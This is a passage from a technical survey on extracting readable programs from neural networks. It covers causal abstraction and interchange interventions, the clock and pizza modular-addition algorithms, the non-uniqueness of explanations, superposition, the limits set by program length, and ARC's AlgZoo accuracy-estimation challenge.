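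Gross and colleagues found some support for this use. Several of their short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The closer a network came to this pattern, the higher its proven accuracy tended to be, even among proofs of the same length.

The main obstacle was that small errors could add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, each error was small. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the total orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small in a real network. If so, a short proof would have to assume the worst case.

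## Testing whether the program follows the network's own steps

Proving that a program and a network give the same output for every input doesn't show that they compute it in the same way. For example, the two groupings of three-bit parity always agree but take different steps. Comparing steps requires an exact definition of when they match, which the theory of causal abstraction provides.

### The formal standard

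The theory describes both the network and the program as sets of variables, each computed from others. The network's variables are the outputs of its units, and the program's variables are the values that its lines compute. *Causal Abstraction* connects them with two maps. The map τ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the program. The map ω turns an intervention on the network, such as fixing some units at given values, into an intervention on the program. The program is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

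τ(network's state after i) = program's state after ω(i)

If the program follows the network's own steps, intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the program. Setting the inputs is also an intervention, so checking that the outputs agree is a special case of this test.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't specify where in the network each program variable is stored. A **constructive abstraction** adds that information by dividing the network's units into separate groups, one for each program variable and one for the units the program ignores. It also gives each variable a rule for computing its value from the units in its group.

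*Causal Abstraction* includes a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output is half their sum. The first two units add up to the distance between the numbers, so the output is half of (distance + x₁ + x₂), which is the larger number.

Here are two programs for the same task. The "compare" program stores one bit that says whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then returns the number that the bit points to. The "distance" program stores the distance d between the numbers and returns (d + x₁ + x₂)/2. Both are always right. To test them, we copy the intermediate value from a run on (2, 9) into a run on (5, 3):

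| | Copied value | Output after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 and 7 in the first two units | (0 + 7 + 8)/2 = 7.5 |
| "Distance" program | d = 7 | (7 + 5 + 3)/2 = 7.5 |
| "Compare" program | bit = 0, so return x₂ | 3 |

Only the "distance" program matches the network. *Causal Abstraction* derives the "compare" program from this network by reducing the two units to a single bit, and presents the program as a constructive abstraction. The program does not meet the definition above, because the bit discards the distance and the network's output depends on it.

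### Scoring partial matches

The usual score for a partial match is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For one program variable, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it as

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [P(b, s) = N(b, s)]

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and the sums run over every base b and source s. P(b, s) is the program's output on b when the variable takes its value from the program's run on s, and N(b, s) is the network's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* uses a more general version that can weight some pairs more than others. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so these pairs test only whether the program and the network normally give the same output.

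The score depends on where the experimenter looks for the variable, which may not have units of its own. In another example from *Causal Abstraction*, a network computes "and" from two bits that its two hidden units store rotated by 20 degrees. The input (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34). If we copy the first unit from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1), the hidden units hold (0.94, 0.94). The output unit undoes the rotation, gets 0.56 and 1.20, and returns 0 because their sum is less than 2. The program returns 1 in the same swap, because its x₁ changes to 1 and its x₂ is already 1. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the network and the program always agree.

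*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations by gradient descent, adjusting them so that the network's outputs after each swap agree with the program's. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method and reports that the learned rotations did at least as well as the best assignment of variables to separate groups of neurons. However, the search optimizes the same score that is supposed to test the program.

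### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task can learn different steps. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59 (keeping the remainder after division by 59). Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, but they used the circle in different ways.

In the **clock** algorithm, the network adds angles. Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers (some networks skip around the circle, so w can be a multiple of 360/59 degrees). The network stores a as (cos wa, sin wa), and b likewise. It then uses the identities

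cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

to find the point for a + b. The score for each possible answer c is cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. This requires multiplying values that come from a by values that come from b, and attention can do that.

In the **pizza** algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 6 + 8 all have the answer 2. Their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

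The midpoint has the coordinates

X = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

Y = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

Since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, the difference |X| − |Y| is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b). A similar combination gives the sine. The network therefore needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily. The score for c is about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

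The extra factor is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, 4 + 10 and 5 + 11 have different answers, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, so the network combines several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles still had 100% accuracy.

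Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in the vector for a and to the same change in the vector for b. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the vectors matters, so both changes have the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. *Distance irrelevance* is low if the correct answer's score depends strongly on a − b, as it should in the pizza algorithm because of the extra factor.

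| | Network with ordinary attention | Network with constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Algorithm | clock | pizza |

Zhong and colleagues also checked the constant-attention network by isolating each of its three main circles and comparing all the scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the clock formula about 75%.

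Distance irrelevance is calculated from the scores alone, so a sufficiently detailed record of outputs is enough to distinguish these two networks. But the usual extracted program would be `(a + b) % 59`, which returns only the answer. It matches both networks on all 3,481 inputs and contains none of the steps that differ between them.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that appeared to mix the two algorithms, and only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Later work suggests that whether clock and pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Anyone who wants an extracted program to match a network's steps therefore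 has to specify how detailed those steps should be.

### Many explanations of one network

If one program passes the swaps, others may too. Méloux and colleagues examined this with a network that computes the XOR of two bits. The network has only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check a huge number of possible explanations. They tried two common ways of explaining a network.

One approach is to find a circuit that gives the right outputs on its own and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with no errors and looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate. A unit's outputs are real numbers, so the reading depends on the cutoff between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit outputs 0.1 when both input bits are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes "or" if the cutoff is 0.2 and "and" if it is 0.7. The 85 circuits had an average of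 535.8 consistent readings each.

The other approach starts with an algorithm and searches for its variables in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two XOR algorithms on this network, and both passed. They found 159 ways to locate the algorithms in the network with a perfect IIA. They also tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth on another network of the same size, and four passed.

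Two of the four formulas, which amount to "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none", are closely related because they compute the same two intermediate facts with 0 and 1 exchanged. The test is also easy to pass because two bits have only four combinations, which gives 16 pairs of base and source. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

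Larger networks had many more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such location, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true counts of circuit readings are higher, because Méloux and colleagues checked only the sparser circuits.

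Some evidence suggests that language models have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in open Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits differed in structure but carried out identical functions, so finding many circuits in a large model doesn't imply that many different programs describe it.

### Matching almost any network to almost any program

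The choice of map can make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the map from network states to program variables to be any one-to-one function on the vectors of a layer, however complicated. They proved that under five conditions, every program for a task then passes every swap on every network that solves the task:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
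- No two inputs produce the same vector at any layer.
- At every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to hold the program's variables in order.
- The network gives the right outputs.

In rough outline, if every input produces a different vector, the vector identifies the input. A complicated enough map can use the vector to look up the input, compute the program's variable from it, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map converts the new combination of coordinates back into a vector that makes the network produce the same output as the program. The map has then done the program's computation, and the network has only supplied distinct vectors and produced outputs from the ones it received.

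Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using a reversible neural network as the map. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The program's one intermediate variable records whether the first or second person named is the giver. With this map, the program reached 100% IIA on untrained Pythia models with random weights. The map could also match the program to two small trained models that can't do the task.

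Checking the model's ordinary outputs would have exposed these cases. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap leaves the network's vector unchanged, so an untrained model still gives the wrong answer. But this check doesn't solve the general problem, because the theorem applies to networks that give the right answers.

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. On another task, IIA for a program that begins by copying its first input stayed near 50% with every kind of map they tried. Further experiments suggested that their reversible network was too small to learn the right map.

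Kolen objected that an extracted automaton's complexity could come from how the observer divides the network's states into regions. An unrestricted map between the network's states and the program's states gives the observer even more freedom, because the map itself can supply the whole program.

### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations. In the experiments with names, Sutter and colleagues found that the score with a linear map roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, while the score with their most complex map was near 100% from the start. The linear map's score therefore seems to depend much more on what the network has learned. But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some are stored in other ways, which a linear map could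 miss.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can also appear to find a variable that isn't there, by combining causally unrelated features that together imitate it. Requiring the map to be linear also doesn't distinguish between the tidy and tangled programs that MIPS extracted from one network, because a linear change of coordinates turns one into the other.

One could instead prefer the explanation whose program and map are simplest in total. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes. A complicated probe can memorize the answers instead of finding information that the network uses, and researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity is enough, because in their experiments it always left more than one explanation. They also ask why one extra node should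 rule an explanation out.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical analysis, accepts that nearly every network implements every algorithm if the maps between them are unrestricted. It suggests looking for an independent account of what a network's states represent, beyond their causal role. Such an account could exclude many maps, but the swap test can't provide it.

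For extraction, the most practical safeguard is probably to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to find it, as Sutter and colleagues did with new names. A map that only looks up familiar inputs should fail on unfamiliar ones. Behavioural tests of the program need the same precaution.

### Accepting a family of explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. If the goal is to predict or control a network, any program that makes this possible may be good enough.

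Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a method for comparing networks. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method then estimates whether two networks share an explanation, without having to say what it is:

1. Find the parts of each network that don't matter for the task, and alter them to produce variants that work in the same way.
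2. Compare the internal vectors of a network with those of its own variant and those of the other network, by measuring how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the network is closer to its own variant.

If the two networks work the same way, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if it is always closer to its own variant.

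Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same solution had high scores. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. On the task of choosing the right name, pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 0.73, pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.92, and pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

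The method could help to check an extracted program if one compiled the program into a network and compared that network with the original. However, it measures similarity only up to a linear transformation, so it depends on an assumption about how networks store information. One also needs to know the circuit to decide which parts of the network are safe to alter, and Méloux and colleagues have shown that there may be more than one such circuit.

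### Networks with planted answers

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose program is already known. Lindner and colleagues proposed using networks compiled with Tracr for this purpose, but the weights of these networks are so orderly that success on them may not carry over to ordinary networks.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the networks more realistic in *InterpBench*. They trained a new transformer for each of 85 programs compiled by Tracr and for a simplified circuit for the task of choosing the right name. They assigned each component of the known circuit to a component of the new network. During training, they made the same swaps in the circuit and the network, and rewarded the network for giving the same output as the circuit.

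An earlier version of this training left components outside the planted circuit free to affect the output, so part of the computation could take place there. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped values in those components and penalized any change in the output. They trained the networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation data. They plotted the weights of one network, which were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

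On 16 of the benchmark's new networks, ACDC was clearly better at finding circuits than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had not clearly separated the two methods.

Part of this advantage may come from how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, so it might do better on ordinary networks. Components outside the planted circuits may also still affect the output, since setting them to zero changed some outputs, although swapping their values or replacing them with averages did not.

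A more basic concern is that these networks are trained to pass swaps at chosen heads and layers, so they store each variable in the kind of place where a method would search for it. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Each network is also tiny and performs one algorithm, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results may not carry over to larger models, but they argue that a method which fails on these networks won't be reliable on large ones. That seems mostly right, except for failures caused by the unusual gradients. Success on these networks is weaker evidence that a method will work on large ones.

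A planted program also may not be the only correct answer. If the network passes the swap tests for another program too, a method that returns that program would be marked wrong. The comparison of ACDC with other methods measured how well they located circuits, which is only part of extracting a program.

### What researchers have compared

Few of the main extraction methods have faced a direct test of the program's intermediate steps. The exceptions are networks restricted in advance, where the match holds by construction. Elsewhere, most of the evidence concerns outputs, either of the whole network or of one component:

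| Method | What is matched | On what inputs | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing hidden states into cells | Outputs, and states through one sample vector per cell | Training and test strings | Whether all vectors in a cell behave alike |
| L* with the network as teacher | Outputs | Strings that L* chooses, training strings, and random strings of up to 1,000 symbols | Other strings, and how the network computes a single step |
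| Formulas for parts of a graph network | Outputs of each component | Simulated particles and halos | Steps inside each component |
| MIPS | Outputs, compared with the task and not the network; hidden states supply the variables | Lists of numbers from each task | Whether changing a hidden state has the effect the program predicts |
| Decompiling to D-RASP | Outputs; each variable corresponds to a path through the network | Random strings of up to 150 symbols | Whether deleted paths do the same job, and swaps of single variables |
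| Transformer Programs | Outputs and states, by construction | All inputs | Whether ordinary transformers use the same algorithm |
| Discrete Transformer | Connections between modules, by construction; outputs of each module | Sample data from each task | Steps inside the small networks, and ordinary transformers |
| Python functions for attention heads | Component effects: a head's attention pattern, and the model's performance after replacement | Simple stories and multiple-choice questions | What the head adds to the residual stream, and whether deleting it would do as little harm |
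| Language models that decompile weights | Outputs | 49,189 states of one game, and further states for three other networks | Changes to the units that the programs describe, and networks from ordinary training |
| Programs checked by a solver | Outputs of a surrogate network | All short sequences from a small alphabet | Whether the surrogate matches the circuit, and the circuit the full model |

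## What limits the methods to small tasks

Most methods that explain a whole network have worked only on small networks trained for one artificial task. On larger networks, the search for a program can take too long. Even with a faster search, the network can store information in a form that the method doesn't recognize, and there may be no short program to find.

### The cost of searching

MIPS tries every way of labelling its clusters of hidden states with bits, and the number of ways, (2ᵇ)! for b bits, soon becomes enormous:

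| Bits | Clusters | Possible labellings | Time at a million labellings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 0.00002 seconds |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 0.04 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | about 2 × 10¹³ | 242 days |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.6 × 10³⁵ | 8 × 10²¹ years |

This may explain why MIPS found programs for the parity of the last two and the last three bits, but not the last four. A network that outputs the parity of the last four bits at every step must store all four, which takes 16 states. *Opening the AI Black Box* doesn't give this as the reason. Labelling also can't be the only obstacle, because MIPS failed to find a program that detects whether the last three bits alternate, a task that needs fewer than eight states.

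A more efficient search could avoid some of this work. Renaming the bits, or swapping 0 and 1 within a bit, gives nearly the same program, and with four bits each labelling has 384 such versions. Trying only one version of each would leave about 54 billion labellings and take 15 hours. With five bits, the search would still take 2 × 10¹⁸ years even after this reduction.

An automaton can also be too large to use, even if it is easy to find. A network that repeats the symbol from k steps earlier has to remember the last k symbols, which can take sᵏ states for an alphabet of s symbols. Remembering five letters of the English alphabet takes 26⁵, or about 12 million, states. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, remembering two tokens takes 2.5 billion. L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with k. Weiss and colleagues mention that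 their method could produce automata with more than 30,000 states for some networks, which is why they set limits on time or size.

A program needs only k variables, but finding their formulas requires another search that grows exponentially. Rewriting the weights directly as code avoids that search, but for one four-layer transformer it produced a program of 16 million lines before pruning.

Researchers can also settle for less detail. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) sorted the hidden states of networks, including some trained on film reviews, into only 2 to 10 clusters. More clusters generally made the models larger and more accurate, although accuracy sometimes fell for the reviews. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020) answered separate questions about a network, each with a short formula in temporal logic, which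 describes the order of events. For a network that matched email patterns, the automata averaged more than 100 states. The formulas were much smaller but less accurate on several of the 19 questions, mostly where the network behaved unexpectedly.

### Features that share directions

Many extraction methods assume that each variable has its own neuron or its own direction in the network's internal space. Under **superposition**, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this word is a name") than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

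Suppose a network stores three features, A, B and C, in just two numbers. It gives each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart, and adds up the arrows of the active features. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the sum extends along that feature's arrow and replaces negative results with zero:

| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
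|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active and too weak when two are. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. This arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

Neither of the two stored numbers represents a single feature, so a rule about either number would mix all three features. A program with three named variables would be easy to read, but it would behave differently from the network whenever features occur together. To match the network exactly, the program would also have to reproduce the interference between features, which has nothing to do with the task.

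Researchers disagree about how common superposition is. Much of the early evidence came from neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image model that detected both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread this evidence, including examples Cammarata helped to find. Many such neurons seem to begin with one pattern and add related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

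In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

If these estimates hold up, researchers could extract programs directly from a language model's neurons without first separating mixed features. But the percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network computes that response. The "do it yourself" neuron would also need several rules in a program, and nobody could predict the last rule from the first.

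Continuous values, which MIPS also could not handle, can give a network infinitely many states even when a program would need only one variable, as when the task is to read real numbers and remember the largest so far.

A network can also spread a computation over many units. Suppose an answer wins by a margin of 5, and 1,000 units each add 0.01 to its score. A pruning method could remove any 400 of these units without changing the answer, so the choice of units is partly arbitrary. The program may still need a line for each of the remaining 600.

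### Facts that have no short program

Suppose a network has memorized a million unrelated facts, each with one of 1,000 equally likely answers. Each answer takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits, so all the answers take about 10 million bits. At 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character, this is about 31,000 lines of code.

Even a cleverly written program could hardly be shorter than the table of answers it reproduces. There are about 2^(10 million) possible tables, and each needs its own program. Since there are far fewer short programs than long ones, fewer than one table in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the table. Even a program that is allowed to get 10% of the facts wrong typically needs about 8.5 million bits. Better search cannot change this. Such a program could be read line by line, but it would be a database of facts rather than an algorithm.

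A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program does not always explain its output. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that plays board games. AlphaZero learned without human data, so in principle the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. A short program could reproduce the network exactly by repeating the training, but reading that program would not show how the network chooses a move.

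A language model probably contains both general rules and memorized facts. An extracted program could separate the two by using a short algorithm that looks up facts in a long table, but the extraction method would first have to work out which weights implement the rules and which store the facts.

A network's weights set an upper limit on the length of the program needed to reproduce it. A network with 432 weights of 32 bits each takes 13,824 bits, or about 43 lines of code, so if it is hard to explain, the length of the program can't be the reason.

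### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published such a network in January 2026 as part of *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC focused on the networks that read a list of random numbers and report the position of the second largest. For the list 3, 8, 5, the answer is the third position.

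Each network updates its hidden state with

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + v xₜ)

and, after the last number, multiplies the hidden state by another matrix to get a score for each position. ARC analysed three sizes:

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
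| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

ARC's unusual standard is that an explanation must give an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, before looking at any weights, one could estimate 10% accuracy for a network that chooses among ten positions. This estimate is legitimate but very poor.

ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications and gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation should do at least as well with the same amount of computation, on average over many similar networks, because a single estimate can be right by luck.

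A stricter test, called surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the unexpected facts that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

The smallest network is easy to follow if one sets its weights by hand. After it reads x₀ and x₁, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is x₁ − x₀ and the score for the second is x₀ − x₁, so the position of the smaller number always scores higher. The trained version is almost the same, but in the regions where it can make mistakes, its weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation relies on 18 yes-or-no checks and two near-equalities worth 11 bits each,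 totaling 40 bits.

Checking every case this way soon becomes impossible. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, so 16 neurons over ten steps have up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

For the 432-weight network, ARC instead looked for neurons with recognizable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate unit. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. This is what they do on the list 3, 8, 5:

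| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers are negative. Another neuron measures how far the latest number falls short of this maximum, and two more do the same with one earlier number left out.

One way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn, take the maximum of the rest, and pick the smallest of these maxima. For 3, 8, 5, the maximum is 8 without the 3, 5 without the 8, and 8 without the 5, so the second-largest number is 5. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network whose 22 hidden neurons compute all ten maxima for a list of ten numbers. The network is 99% accurate.

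The hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one, which has only 16 hidden neurons, most of them without a known counterpart in the hand-built network. ARC described five neurons with sparse connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. Even the five descriptions are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors combine. The same problem weakened the short proofs of Gross and colleagues. The two networks also behave differently. Their accuracies imply that on at least 3.7% of all lists, the hand-built network is right and the trained one is wrong.

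### Progress since January 2026

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as efficiently as sampling does, and said that success on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough. Readers of the LessWrong forum took up the challenge, and one of them approximated the inputs to four neurons as weighted sums of the two largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The fit was very close, with an R² of 0.992, but the reader did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

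Another reader, Martin Keane, set all the inputs except the largest two to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100%. The network seemed to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two came first. Removing almost any neuron severely damaged the network, so pruning would not have simplified it much. Keane also noted that the later steps combine into a single matrix once you know which neurons are on at each step.

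These findings describe more of the mechanism than ARC's original analysis did. But a reply pointed out that an accuracy estimate would have to deduce the correlations from the weights rather than observe them in test runs. Neither reader appears to have posted an estimate that meets ARC's standard.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself has had more success with untrained networks. Its 2026 post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers feed-forward networks with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it estimated the average output more accurately than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations.

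These wide random networks have 327,680 weights, yet they are easier to analyse by this standard than a trained network with 432. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why the trained network is hard to analyse. Simple approximations describe the combined effect of the units well in a wide random network, but training can create specific relationships between units that these approximations leave out. ARC expects its method would need extra information about which relationships to track.

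The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also worked on trained networks with two layers, which its *Competing with sampling* lists among the areas of progress. But in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) opened a contest that again concerns random networks, now with eight hidden layers. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure.

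There may be no method that works for every network. According to the same post, most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Someone could hide a network's algorithm this way. Ordinary training does not deliberately scramble anything, so this worst case may never arise in practice. ARC hopes to get around the problem by recording new structure as it forms during training.

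### What works on larger models

Researchers have reached much larger systems by making weaker claims or explaining smaller parts:

| Claim | Largest system so far | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation predicts accuracy about as efficiently as sampling | Trained recurrent network with 32 weights | Depends on approximate symmetries |
| A program matches a whole transformer after ordinary training | Transformers with four layers | One artificial task per network |
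| A program matches a whole network that a language model wrote | Game-playing network with 20,486 weights | Only 815 weights are nonzero |
| A proof covers a circuit that contains a program | Model the size of GPT-2 small, about 124 million weights | Modified model and 1,280 prompts |
| Formulas replace feed-forward layers | Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 1.5 billion weights | Perplexity rises, and the variables have no clear meaning |
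| Python functions predict attention patterns | Llama-3B, about 3 billion weights | Covers only where each head attends |
| Descriptions say what single neurons respond to | Models with trillions of weights | Preliminary, and not programs |

Finding a function for each part of a network separately limits the computation needed, because the number of searches grows only in proportion to the number of parts. However, small errors in many parts can add up, and the separate functions do not explain how the parts work together.

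Sparse training addresses the representation problem by making features less likely to share neurons. But it takes a lot of compute, and its results apply to existing dense models only if researchers can link those models to the sparse ones.

Automated agents may help most with search. They can propose a hypothesis about a network, test it with code and revise it, as the forum readers did by hand. Agents have already decompiled the Breakout network, whose weights a language model had written from a plan. The AlgZoo networks, which come from ordinary training, would be a harder test. They are public and small enough for an agent to read every weight, and a computer can score an accuracy estimate, so no one has to judge whether the explanation sounds convincing.
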